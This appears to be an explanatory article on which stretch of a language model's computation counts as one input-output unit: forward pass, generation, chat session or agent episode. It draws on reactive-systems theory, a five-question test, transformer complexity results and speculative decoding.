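# What counts as one input-output unit of a language model: forward pass, generation, chat session or agent episode

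## Transformational systems, reactive systems and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and similar products run that computation repeatedly to produce their output. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it computes, and these normally stay the same while people use the model.

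People describe the same language model in ways that seem to contradict each other. An engineer may say that the model is just a function that takes in text, returns probabilities and does nothing more until someone supplies more text. A colleague who has watched the model spend an afternoon repairing a program, opening files, running tests and changing its approach when a test failed, may say that it is an agent. Both descriptions fit a real stretch of computation, but the engineer is describing a fraction of a second of arithmetic and the colleague is describing an afternoon of work. Neither has said which stretch should count as one step from input to output. A *unit* is a stretch of computation that someone proposes to count as one such step.

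Computer scientists had words for the underlying contrast decades before large language models existed.

### Transformational and reactive systems

A *transformational* system takes an input, computes an output and stops. A compiler, for example, has the whole source file at the start, translates it into instructions that a processor can run, and exits. To specify such a system, an engineer has to say which outputs are right for which inputs. Mathematically, the specification is a function from inputs to outputs or, where several outputs would do equally well, a relation, meaning a set of acceptable input-output pairs (x, y).

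Not every system fits that description. Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, singled out a broad class of systems whose behaviour engineers had no satisfactory way of describing, and called them *reactive*. Harel had met the problem at Israel Aircraft Industries, which he advised one day a week from December 1982. The company was building a fighter called the Lavi, and he worked with the team responsible for its avionics, the aircraft's electronics. Harel recalled in *Statecharts in the Making* that the radar experts could give the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but the team struggled to say what happens when the pilot presses a certain button on the stick. The specification filled two volumes of 900 or 1,000 pages each. A clause in one volume would specify one response, and a clause in the other would specify a different one for the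 case in which a missile had locked on to a ground target. After eight or nine such questions, even the customer, the air force, often had no answer. The name came later, on a plane trip, when Harel complained that such systems had no name and Amir Pnueli suggested "reactive".

A reactive system is one whose job is ongoing interaction with its environment, so describing it means describing its behaviour over time. According to Harel's *Statecharts* (1987), an input/output relation is usually enough to specify a transformational system, but for a reactive system the engineer has to say in which orders things may happen, counting both what the system receives and what it does, and sometimes how quickly one must follow another. Harel's examples of reactive systems include telephones, cars, operating systems, avionics and the user interfaces of much ordinary software.

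The main worked example in that paper is Harel's own digital wristwatch, whose behaviour a list of input-output pairs can't fully describe. Pressing the button labelled *d* brings up the date if the watch is showing the time, and brings back the time if it is showing the date. A table of inputs and outputs therefore has no single right entry for "press *d*", because the output depends on what happened before. The watch also goes back to the time without a press if the wearer leaves the date on display for about two minutes, and the table would have no row for that output.

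Pnueli later made the idea more precise in work with Zohar Manna. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines a reactive system as one that mainly exists to keep interacting with its environment, rather than to compute a result and stop. Such a program is specified by its behaviours, the sequences of states or events that it generates as it runs. A *property* is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can generate belongs to the set.

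Manna and Pnueli then distinguish, following the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, between *safety* properties (some bad thing never happens) and *liveness* properties (some good thing eventually happens). These are technical terms, not specific to AI safety. For a program that should end, the safety property is that the result is correct if the program ends, and the liveness property is that it does end. A program that keeps running has many more properties to specify. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a set of processes that share something only one of them may use at a time. A specification that only forbids two processes from using it together could be met by never letting any process use it. The specification must also require that every process that requests it eventually gets a turn. Neither requirement refers to a final result.

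A system is reactive if the things people require of it concern what happens while it runs. Halting does not quite separate transformational systems from reactive ones, since a reactive interaction such as a phone call also ends. Manna and Pnueli treat every computation as an infinite sequence of states for convenience, and when a program halts, they extend the sequence by endlessly repeating a state or adding dummy events.

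One machine can also contain both kinds of system. Measuring the distance to a target is transformational, with a signal going in and a distance coming out, but in the Lavi it was part of a reactive aircraft. *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990) describes a design tool built around this arrangement. The engineer can write the lowest-level activities as input/output transformations in ordinary code, while a separate diagram of states and events specifies when each activity starts and stops. A transformational program can also have reactive parts. Manna and Pnueli count all concurrent programs, those made of parts that run at the same time, as reactive whatever the purpose of the whole, because one has to study each part through its interaction with the others. A program that only sorts a list can still consist of parts that constantly exchange messages, so whether it is called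 transformational or reactive depends on where one draws the boundary.

### Who sets the pace

Researchers who designed programming languages for industrial control divided the reactive class further. *Synchronous Programming of Reactive Systems* (Halbwachs, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of system. Transformational systems have their inputs at the start and deliver their outputs when they terminate. *Interactive* systems, such as operating systems, interact continuously with their environment at their own rate. *Reactive* systems, in this narrower sense, do so at a rate set by the environment. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) explained the narrower sense by saying that the environment cannot wait. A program that asks for a file can wait until the operating system delivers it, but an aircraft in flight cannot pause while its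 control software catches up, so a correct answer that comes too late is a failure.

Halbwachs adds that the output of a reactive system in the narrow sense is generally determined by its inputs and when they arrive, whereas most interactive systems lack this determinism. For example, what an operating system does with a request may depend on how busy the processor is and which other programs are competing for it.

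The two vocabularies sometimes conflict: Manna and Pnueli call operating systems reactive, while Halbwachs calls them interactive. The broad sense of "reactive" is more useful for language models, because the first question is whether a system interacts at all, and the pace matters only in some cases. Under Halbwachs's scheme, an ordinary chatbot would be interactive, because the user waits for the reply, though a slow one is a nuisance. A model that holds a live spoken conversation comes closer to the narrow sense of "reactive", because the user may keep talking.

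### From tokens to a reply

A language model works on *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into a sequence of tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary.

The network then performs a *forward pass*: one run over the tokens available to it, which yields a probability distribution for the next token. Inside the pass, each token number becomes a list of numbers, a vector, and the vectors go through a stack of layers. Every layer contains a step called attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. At the end the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into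 probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p(i) is the probability that token i comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, after "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get a probability of 0.9, and all the other tokens would share the remaining 0.1.

The forward pass ends with a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate and much simpler piece of code then chooses a token. It can always take the most probable one or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Many systems have a setting called temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading candidates, while a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable.

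To get more than one token, the software repeats the cycle:

1. Run a forward pass over the tokens so far.
2. Choose a token from the resulting distribution.
3. Append it to the sequence.
4. Go back to step 1, unless something has ended the process.

This repeated cycle, from a request until something ends it, is a *generation*. It usually ends with a *stop token*, a special entry in the vocabulary that the user never sees. The network learns in training to give that token a high probability where a reply should finish. When the choosing step picks it, the serving software (which runs the model for its users) ends the generation. A length limit or a user pressing the stop button can also end it. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of 300 tokens takes 301 forward passes, the last of which yields the stop token.

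If the cycle were implemented exactly as described, the network would process the whole text again for every new token. Serving software avoids most of that work with a *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens already processed.

### Conversations, tools and tasks

The weights do not change when a user sends a message, so a model given only the second message would have no information about the first. Chat software therefore keeps a transcript of the messages and replies in order, with special tokens to mark whose turn each one is. For every new reply, it gives the model the transcript so far, ending with the latest message. A *chat session* is a series of user messages and model replies that share one growing transcript. Each reply is a separate generation with a longer input than the one before, and because that input includes the earlier messages,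 the model seems to the user to remember them.

A model can also produce a *tool call*, which is text that outside software executes, feeding the result back to the model. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, and the developer has given the model access to a weather service. The model may produce a short text in an agreed format that names the service and the city. Software outside the model recognises the format, sends the request to the weather service and adds the forecast to the transcript as new input. The model then writes its answer. The network still only produces probabilities for tokens, but tool calls can have effects outside the conversation, such as running a program, deleting a file or sending an email.

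The *harness* is the ordinary software that builds the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and determines when to call it again. A harness for a simple chatbot does little more than keep the transcript. A harness for a coding agent may let the model read and edit files, then run the tests, add any errors to the model's input and call it again, dozens or hundreds of times, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. An *agent episode* consists of all the model calls and tool calls made for one task, from assignment to finish.

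Someone who calls a language model a function, or a tool, could thus have any of four units in mind:

- A forward pass takes in the available tokens and yields one probability distribution, typically in a fraction of a second.
- A generation runs from a request to whatever ends the reply, and may take anything from a second to many minutes.
- A chat session lasts as long as the user keeps adding to the same transcript, which may be for weeks.
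- An agent episode covers everything that the model and its harness do for one task, including the effects of tool calls on files, websites and other people's machines.

The choice of unit matters for some AI safety arguments, which hold that certain systems, called tools, are safer than agents because they answer and then stop. A forward pass always stops after its answer, but an agent episode may include hundreds of answers, each followed by another action.

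## How to test whether a stretch of computation is an input-output unit

Anyone who proposes a unit has to say where it starts, where it ends, what its input is and what its output is. Take a program that converts dollars into euros and looks up the day's exchange rate. If its input is only the amount in dollars, the same input gives different outputs on different days, so the unit doesn't behave like a function. If the rate is also part of the input, the same input always gives the same output, and the unit behaves like a function even though the program hasn't changed.

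Once the proposal is definite, five questions test it.

| Question | Answer needed to pass | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is everything that the output depends on available at the start? | Yes | A program that counts the words in a file | A program that takes no input and prints the current time |
| 2. Does any input arrive before the output is complete? | No | An overnight payroll run | An installer that stops halfway to ask where to put the files |
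| 3. Does it end, and what ends it? | Yes, it ends by itself | A program that sorts a list | A web server, which runs until someone shuts it down |
| 4. Does it leave carried state, meaning anything that can change the output of a later run? | No | A program that converts miles into kilometres | A spelling checker that remembers the words a user adds |
| 5. Does it affect the outside world before it delivers its output? | No | A tax calculator that only displays the amount due | A booking program that charges a card and then shows a confirmation |

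If a stretch of computation passes all five tests, a long enough table of inputs and outputs could replace it, and an outside observer could tell the difference only by speed. A table could not replace the examples that fail. It would have no single correct entry for the current time, no complete input to look up for the installer, and no final output to list for the web server. It would go out of date whenever a user added a word to the spelling checker, and looking up a booking in it would not charge anyone's card.

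Random choices make it harder to say what is available at the start. A program that shuffles a deck of cards produces a different order each time, so its output depends on more than the deck. Programs often get their random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called a seed. The shuffle passes the test if the seed counts as part of the input. Otherwise, one can still list the possible outputs for each input with their probabilities, but that describes a relation rather than a function.

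Programs once rarely received input while running. Utrecht University's *Lecture 9. Input and output* describes a time when all programs were batch programs. People supplied the program and its input, then waited hours for the output. Today, whether a stretch of computation takes in input after it begins often depends on where the stretch starts. Suppose a person types in names one at a time, and after the last name the program prints them all in alphabetical order. A stretch that begins with the first name takes in more input along the way, but one that begins after the last name does not, provided its input includes all the names. Starting later does no harm here, because the program showed the person nothing between the first name and the last, so no name could be a reaction to an earlier output.

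What ends a stretch of computation can affect its output. If a chess program searches until its time runs out, a faster computer examines more positions in the same time and may choose a different move. The output then depends on the time limit and the speed of the machine, so both belong in the input.

Data left over from an earlier computation counts as carried state only if it can change a later output. For example, a web browser keeps copies of pictures so that it doesn't have to download them again. While the copies match the originals, they only make the page load faster. If the website has since replaced a picture, the old copy becomes carried state because it changes what the user sees.

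The question about outside effects needs some judgement, because every computation has some, such as using electricity and warming the room. An effect counts if a crash before the program delivered its output would leave someone with something to put right. The booking program's charge to the card counts, because a crash just after it would leave the customer having paid without receiving a confirmation.

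### Adding the state to both sides

It is easy to cheat on this test. Harel's digital wristwatch had no single right output for a press of the button *d*. The difficulty disappears if the input includes the *state* of the watch, here what it is already showing, and the output includes the new state:

(state, input) → (new state, output)

The table for the button then has these rows:

- (showing the time, press *d*) → (showing the date, switch the display to the date)
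- (showing the date, press *d*) → (showing the time, switch the display to the time)
- (showing the date, two minutes pass) → (showing the time, switch the display to the time)

A machine in this form is called a *Mealy machine*, after George Mealy, who described it in 1955. It has a set of states S, a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O and a function from S × I to S × O. The watch's return to showing the time without a press also fits this form if we count the passing of two minutes as an input.

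Researchers routinely describe reactive systems this way. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2014) treats such a system as a machine that reads inputs, writes outputs and updates its state at every step. Kok's *A Fully Abstract Semantics for Data Flow Nets* specifies each component of a network by a function from its inputs and state to a set of possible pairs of new state and outputs. The function returns a set because some components make arbitrary choices.

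The state can be as large as one likes. Stanford University's *A Problem With I/O* gives the example of a command that prints a line of text, an effect outside the program. On paper, one can rewrite the command as a function that takes the text and a world, and returns a new world in which the text has appeared. One could rewrite charging a card the same way. If the whole world counts as both input and output, no step has missing inputs, carried state or outside effects.

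A description that fits every program can't separate one kind of program from another. It also leaves out the part of the machine that stores the state after each step and supplies it for the next, which in the watch is a chip. Calling the watch just a function is correct for a single press if the memory is counted as part of the input, but the actual watch includes the memory. The five questions therefore apply to the input and output that the person making the claim had in mind. If the claim is true only with extra state in the input, the answer should specify which state and what stores it.

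### Functions from histories

One can also describe a whole interaction, without mentioning state, as a function whose input is everything the system has received so far and whose output is its next action. For a chess player, this function would give a move for every possible record of the game so far.

Haskell, a programming language built around functions in the mathematical sense, once used this idea for all input and output. Dean (2010) wrote on a Haskell mailing list that the 1992 report on version 1.2 of the language gave a complete program the type [Response] -> [Request], which is a function from a list of responses to a list of requests. Dean added that it was awkward to program that way. According to *Interpreting synchronized streams (pre-IO monad Haskell)*, a request might be to read a file or to add text to an output channel, and a response might be a piece of text or a report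 of success or failure.

That looks like one function with one input and one output, but the input list does not exist when the program starts. Write f for the program and E for its environment, which is everything that responds to it. The requests r and responses a then come about in this order:

1. r₁ = f( ), since the program has received nothing yet
2. a₁ = E(r₁)
3. r₂ = f(a₁)
4. a₂ = E(r₁, r₂)
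5. r₃ = f(a₁, a₂)

Each response depends on the requests before it, so writing out the list a₁, a₂, … in advance would require knowing both how the program will behave and how the environment will respond. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2006), in *Interactive Computation*, also note that in interaction in general, later inputs can depend on earlier outputs, and that one cannot assume the environment is computable, because it may include people.

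A program playing a guessing game differs from an ordinary function because its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Suppose a player thinks of the number 37 and a program tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A program that first asks "Is it more than 50?" receives "no", while one that first asks "Is it odd?" receives "yes", even though the player and the number are the same. By contrast, the list given to a sorting program doesn't depend on what the program does.

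### Why input-output pairs can be too little information

In 1974 the computer scientist Gilles Kahn showed that one can describe a network of deterministic components by listing which sequences of outputs can go with which sequences of inputs, ignoring the order of events. Deterministic components always respond to the same inputs in the same way. In 1981 Jarvis Dean Brock and William Ackerman found that this method fails for *nondeterministic* components, a result known as the Brock-Ackerman anomaly. Nondeterministic components can respond to the same inputs in more than one way.

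Hildebrandt, Panangaden and Winskel's *A Relational Model of Non-Deterministic Dataflow* gives a very small example of this kind. Component A sends a signal, waits for one, and then sends another. Component B chooses arbitrarily at the start either to send one signal and stop, or to wait for a signal and then send two.

At any given moment, components A and B may each have sent zero or one signal without input, and zero, one or two with input. But they behave differently when each component's output is connected to its own input, so that every signal it sends also comes back to it. A sends a signal, receives it and sends a second. B either sends one signal and stops, or waits forever for a signal that only it could have sent.

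These lists match only because they include unfinished outputs. If A and B run to the end without input, A always sends one signal, whereas B may send none. *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation* (Brock, 1983) gives a slightly larger example in which the finished outputs match too. Two components, S₁ and S₂, each have a left and a right input. Each component makes two copies of the first number to arrive on each input, mixes the copies in an arbitrary order and sends out the first two numbers of the mixture. If only the left input receives a number, x, the output is x x. If the right input also receives a number, y, the output can be x x, x y, y x or y y. The possible outputs are the same for both components, which differ only in that S₁ sends its first number as soon as it has one, while S₂ waits until it has the second.

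Brock then multiplies each output number by five, feeds it back into the right input, and puts a single 1 into the left input. S₁ sends out a 1, so a 5 comes back on the right, and the second number can be either the remaining 1 or the 5. The possible outputs are 1 1 and 1 5. S₂ sends nothing until it has picked both numbers, so it can pick only the two copies of 1, and its only possible output is 1 1.

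A list of input-output pairs leaves out which inputs a component had to wait for before producing each output. Brock adds that information with what he calls scenarios, each of which is an input-output pair together with a record of which values had to come before which others.

The anomaly cannot arise with a component that always receives its whole input before it sends any output and carries nothing over to its next run, because there is no further order to record. If a unit passes this test, an engineer can feed each output into the next input and still work out what the loop can do from the unit's input-output pairs and the loop's wiring. If a unit takes in more input after it has started sending output, the pairs may not be enough, and the engineer needs to know the possible sequences of events.

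### Whether interaction goes beyond algorithms

The computer scientist Peter Wegner drew a much stronger conclusion from the difference between computing an answer and interacting. He claimed that interactive machines are strictly more powerful than algorithms. He compared them with the *Turing machine*, an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Wegner argued that a Turing machine must have its whole input on the tape before it begins, so it cannot do what a machine that receives new input while running can do.

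Dina Goldin and Wegner made the idea more exact in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (1998), which introduced the *persistent Turing machine*. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) defines it as a machine that performs an endless series of ordinary Turing-machine computations. Each computation starts when the machine reads an input and ends when it produces an output, and an extra tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next. For example, a machine that keeps a running total outputs 3, 7 and 12 when given 3, 4 and 5 in turn. Erasing the extra tape after every output would leave the machine with no total to add to. The 2004 paper proves that machines that don't keep the tape's contents between computations, which it calls amnesic, are less expressive.

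*Behavior and Expressiveness of Persistent Turing Machines* (Goldin and Wegner, 1999) characterises a machine's behaviour by its streams of inputs and outputs, and defines expressiveness relative to that behaviour. By this measure, a machine that can produce more kinds of behaviour over time is more expressive, even if an ordinary Turing machine could compute every step.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) are among the critics who have objected to the claim about power. In *Are there new models of computation*, they imagine a computer that learns from what people type into it, while a paper tape records every keystroke. If someone later feeds the tape into a second, identical computer, it goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although its whole input was on the tape from the start. They also show how to turn an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one, which is still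 a Turing machine but doesn't stop. Wherever the program would halt, one makes it return to its starting state and read more input, leaving its working tape as it is.

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, an unsigned teaching note, criticizes Wegner for offering neither a formal definition of an interactive system nor a proof. It also points out that two programs exchanging messages have an algorithmic description if we model both, but the same exchange becomes interaction if we model only the first and count the second as its environment. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, object that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. If so, the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

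The objections succeed against the claim that interactive machines can compute more than Turing machines. Cockshott and Michaelson reasonably ask for a problem that Turing machines cannot solve but that some interactive machine that could actually exist can solve, and persistent Turing machines do not provide one. Cockshott and Michaelson do grant one practical difference: a computer without input can never produce more information than it started with, while outside input keeps adding some.

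But the replayed tape does not turn a conversation into a single input-output step, because the tape exists only if the first conversation took place. A different program given the same tape would receive answers to questions it had not asked, as the two guessing programs would if they swapped their lists of answers. ERCIM News' *When Turing Meets Milner* describes a more modest approach, which keeps the computable function unchanged and adds the *executable process*. This is a behaviour that a computer can exhibit while it interacts with its environment. A system can therefore be reactive without computing anything that a Turing machine could not. So the fact that a Turing machine could run any given chatbot does not settle whether a conversation with that chatbot is one input-output unit.

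### A worked trace

One short exchange can serve as the test case for all the units of a language model, extending the earlier example of a user who asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. The model writes 80 tokens, ending in the tool call to the weather service, then reads the forecast and writes a 50-token answer. The user then asks what to wear, and the model replies in 30 tokens without calling a tool. These counts include the stop tokens.

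At one forward pass per generated token, the total is 80 + 50 + 30 = 160 passes. The pass that produces the first token of a reply also processes the new part of the transcript, so that processing adds no extra passes.

| Unit | Count | Tokens in each |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 160 | 1 |
| Generation | 3 | 80, 50 and 30 |
| User turn (one user message and all that the model writes before the next) | 2 | 130 and 30 |
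| Chat session | 1 | 160 |
| Agent episode | 1 or 2 | 160, or 130 and 30 |

The count is three generations if the first one ends with the tool call and the harness then starts a new one. The count can change depending on where the tool runs.

The number of agent episodes depends on how one defines "task" and "agent". If answering each question is a task, there are two episodes, one about the rain and one about the clothes. If the task is to help the user get ready for a day in Lisbon, both questions belong to one episode. Someone who uses "agent" only for work with tools might count the first 130 tokens as the only episode and call the rest ordinary chat. The record of tokens, calls and messages is the same in each case, so one can't use it to choose between these counts.

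Two inputs arrive partway through the exchange, the forecast after token 80 and the follow-up question after token 130. Both depend on what the model has already written. If it had put Porto instead of Lisbon in the tool call, it would have received a different forecast, and the user might have asked a different question.

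## Testing the single forward pass

### What goes in and what comes out

Call the vocabulary V, the tokens so far x₁ to xₙ, and the network with its trained weights f. A forward pass then has this signature:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = p

The output p is a list of probabilities p(v), one for every token v in V, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 numbers.

A separate step outside the network picks a token from that list. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore call the forward computation deterministic even though the text it leads to may be random. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that the usual ways of picking a token all adjust the distribution and then draw from it. Always taking the top token is the case where the adjustment sets every other probability to zero.

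The first pass of a generation processes the whole prompt, a phase engineers call prefill. Each later pass processes only the token just chosen, as 157 of the 160 passes in the Lisbon exchange do. The other 3 start a generation and process new text from the user or the weather service. According to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026), arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, because the processor can work on all the prompt's tokens at once. The speed of later passes depends mainly on how fast the processor can fetch data from memory.

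Later passes can be so small because of masking, which in the models behind most chatbots lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. Adding a token at the end therefore leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, and the new position can get what it needs from them through the KV cache. As the hardware runs it, a later pass has the form (cache, new token) → (longer cache, distribution). This is the form of a Mealy machine, but the cache adds no information beyond the tokens and the weights, because anyone who has both could recompute it.

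### The five questions

In exact arithmetic, a forward pass does better on the five questions than any other candidate.

The distribution depends only on the tokens and the weights, which are all available at the start. The weights count as part of the program, so a new version of the model is a new function. No input arrives partway through, and a message that the user types during a pass has to wait for a later one. The pass ends by itself after the last layer, and the number of layers does not depend on the text. It carries no state into later passes, since the same tokens give the same distribution whatever the model processed in between. If the pass crashed just before the end, nothing would need repair, because the software could run it again.

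The condition about exact arithmetic matters because real chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on which other users' requests the chip is handling.

A lookup table could therefore replace a forward pass in principle, but it would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering only the inputs that are exactly ten tokens long would take 10⁵⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

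### What one pass can compute

The fixed number of layers also limits what a pass can compute. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the whole chain has to fit into the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized and proved this observation for *transformers*, the type of network described here and the basis of nearly all large language models. In plain words, a single pass can solve only problems that many processors working in parallel could solve in a constant amount of time.

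The formal version uses *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates that take in and put out zeros and ones. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A *threshold gate* counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length n, if the depth stays constant and the size grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². The circuits are *uniform* if a single Turing machine can write out the circuit for any n using an amount of memory proportional to log n. Without that condition, the circuits for different lengths need have nothing in common, and the class would even include problems that no algorithm can solve. The theorem then reads:

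A transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n)-bit arithmetic on an input of n tokens can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰.

O(log n) bits are enough to label every position in a text of n tokens. For 100,000 tokens, that takes 17 bits. More exact arithmetic would not help much, since Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

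TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers and sorting a list, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. But it probably does not include determining whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, or whether a set of facts and if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups, given a list of swaps between pairs of cups, is another problem that is probably outside TC⁰. A machine with five states, one for each cup, can solve it by reading the list in order. A transformer that has to answer in a single forward pass cannot solve it for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class believed to be larger.

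The phrase "of every length" matters because, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and a transformer may solve small cases easily. For instance, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, and 20 rounds would cover about a million swaps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the if-then rules, where each deduction may depend on the one before.

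Most of these limits also depend on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as an open question whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, the theorem would not rule out any problem in P.

A recent breakthrough has not changed this. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. The proof shows that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than polynomially many gates to compute the *permanent* of a large square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. But such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. The permanent is a partial exception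 to the reliance on conjecture, because Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute it if they meet a stricter uniformity condition than the one in the theorem above.

### What a chain of passes can compute

The theorem does not cover a model that takes its own earlier output as input, which is what happens in a generation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, examined that case. They build the choice of token into the function, so that f maps a text x straight to its next token, and they define k repeated runs like this, with a dot for appending:

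f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

How much the repetition adds depends on how many tokens the model may generate before it answers:

| Tokens generated before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some other problems |
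| Up to a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the cup-swapping task, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each forward pass then needs only the last position and the next swap, and the model writes about a thousand tokens for a list of a thousand swaps.

The proof for P works similarly, with the transformer imitating a Turing machine. Each generated token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the next pass adds up all the moves so far, finds the last step at which the machine was at the same place, and looks up what it wrote there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result, that a shallow transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, by generating T tokens,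 for any T that is polynomial in n.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of a standard layer component, and they consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model impractical because of the computation required. Still, the results suggest that a model can carry out some long calculations over many passes even when a single forward pass is too shallow for them. If a model follows the ball through a thousand swaps by writing down its position after each one, each pass handles one swap, and only the loop of passes follows the ball through all of them.

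A single forward pass is shallow because its depth is fixed, not because it writes no tokens along the way. *Looped* transformers run the same layers several times before they produce any output, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes how they too can carry out step-by-step algorithms. Anyone who proposes one pass of such a model as the unit would have to say how many loops it includes.

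### Several tokens from one pass

The count of 160 passes for the Lisbon exchange assumed one pass for each token. Serving software often needs fewer, thanks to *speculative decoding*, which *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) calls widely adopted. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. In the version that Leviathan and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

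1. The small model drafts g tokens, one after another.
2. The large model runs one pass over the text so far and the whole draft. Thanks to masking, this gives the distribution that it would have produced at each drafted position, plus one for the position after the draft.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. If the small model gave a token v the probability q(v) and the large model gives it p(v), the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)).
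4. At the first rejection, the software throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)). If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's last distribution.

The rule in steps 3 and 4 gives the output the same distribution as the large model alone. Suppose the small model gives "rain" 0.8 and "sun" 0.2, while the large one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The small model drafts "rain" 80% of the time, and the software keeps three quarters of those drafts, so "rain" appears 60% of the time. In the other 20% of cases where the small model drafts "rain", the software rejects it and outputs "sun" instead. The small model drafts "sun" 20% of the time, and the software always keeps it, so "sun" appears 40% of the time. The same calculation works for any two distributions, because min(p(v), q(v)) + max(0, p(v) − q(v))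 = p(v).

Suppose now that each drafted token has the same probability a of being acceptable, independently of the others. The first drafted token survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on, and the large model always supplies one more. The expected number of tokens for each pass of the large model is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 4 this is (1 − 0.32768) / 0.2, or about 3.4. The 160 tokens of the Lisbon exchange would then take about 48 passes of the large model and about 190 of the small one.

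An acceptance rate of 0.8 is near the top of the 0.53 to 0.82 range that *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* quotes from the original experiments. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of 0.54 when a model with one billion weights drafted for one with seven billion. At g = 4, that rate would mean about 2.1 tokens per pass. Acceptance can also vary with the position in the draft, so *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) replaces each power of a with a product of separate rates.

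The gain in speed is smaller than the drop in passes, because drafting takes time and the large model wastes work on rejected tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that if the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, a provider could serve 66% more tokens with Llama 3 70B, and twice as many with the larger Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token.

Speculative decoding matters for the choice of unit because one run of the hardware no longer corresponds to one evaluation of the function f. The function still maps one text to one distribution, but with g = 4, a single run evaluates it for five texts at once, and the software may discard up to four of the results. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a sentence of 38 tokens took 9 runs of the larger model, a number that nobody could work out from the sentence alone.

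*Multi-token prediction* can work without the separate small model. *AdaMTP* (2026) describes the usual design, in which extra output components (heads) share the main network and predict tokens further ahead. The model then checks these guesses in a single pass, as in speculative decoding. Other systems keep a separate drafter, like the one whose performance *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studied. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) gets guesses about several future tokens from ordinary models without extra training, by adding placeholder tokens to their input.

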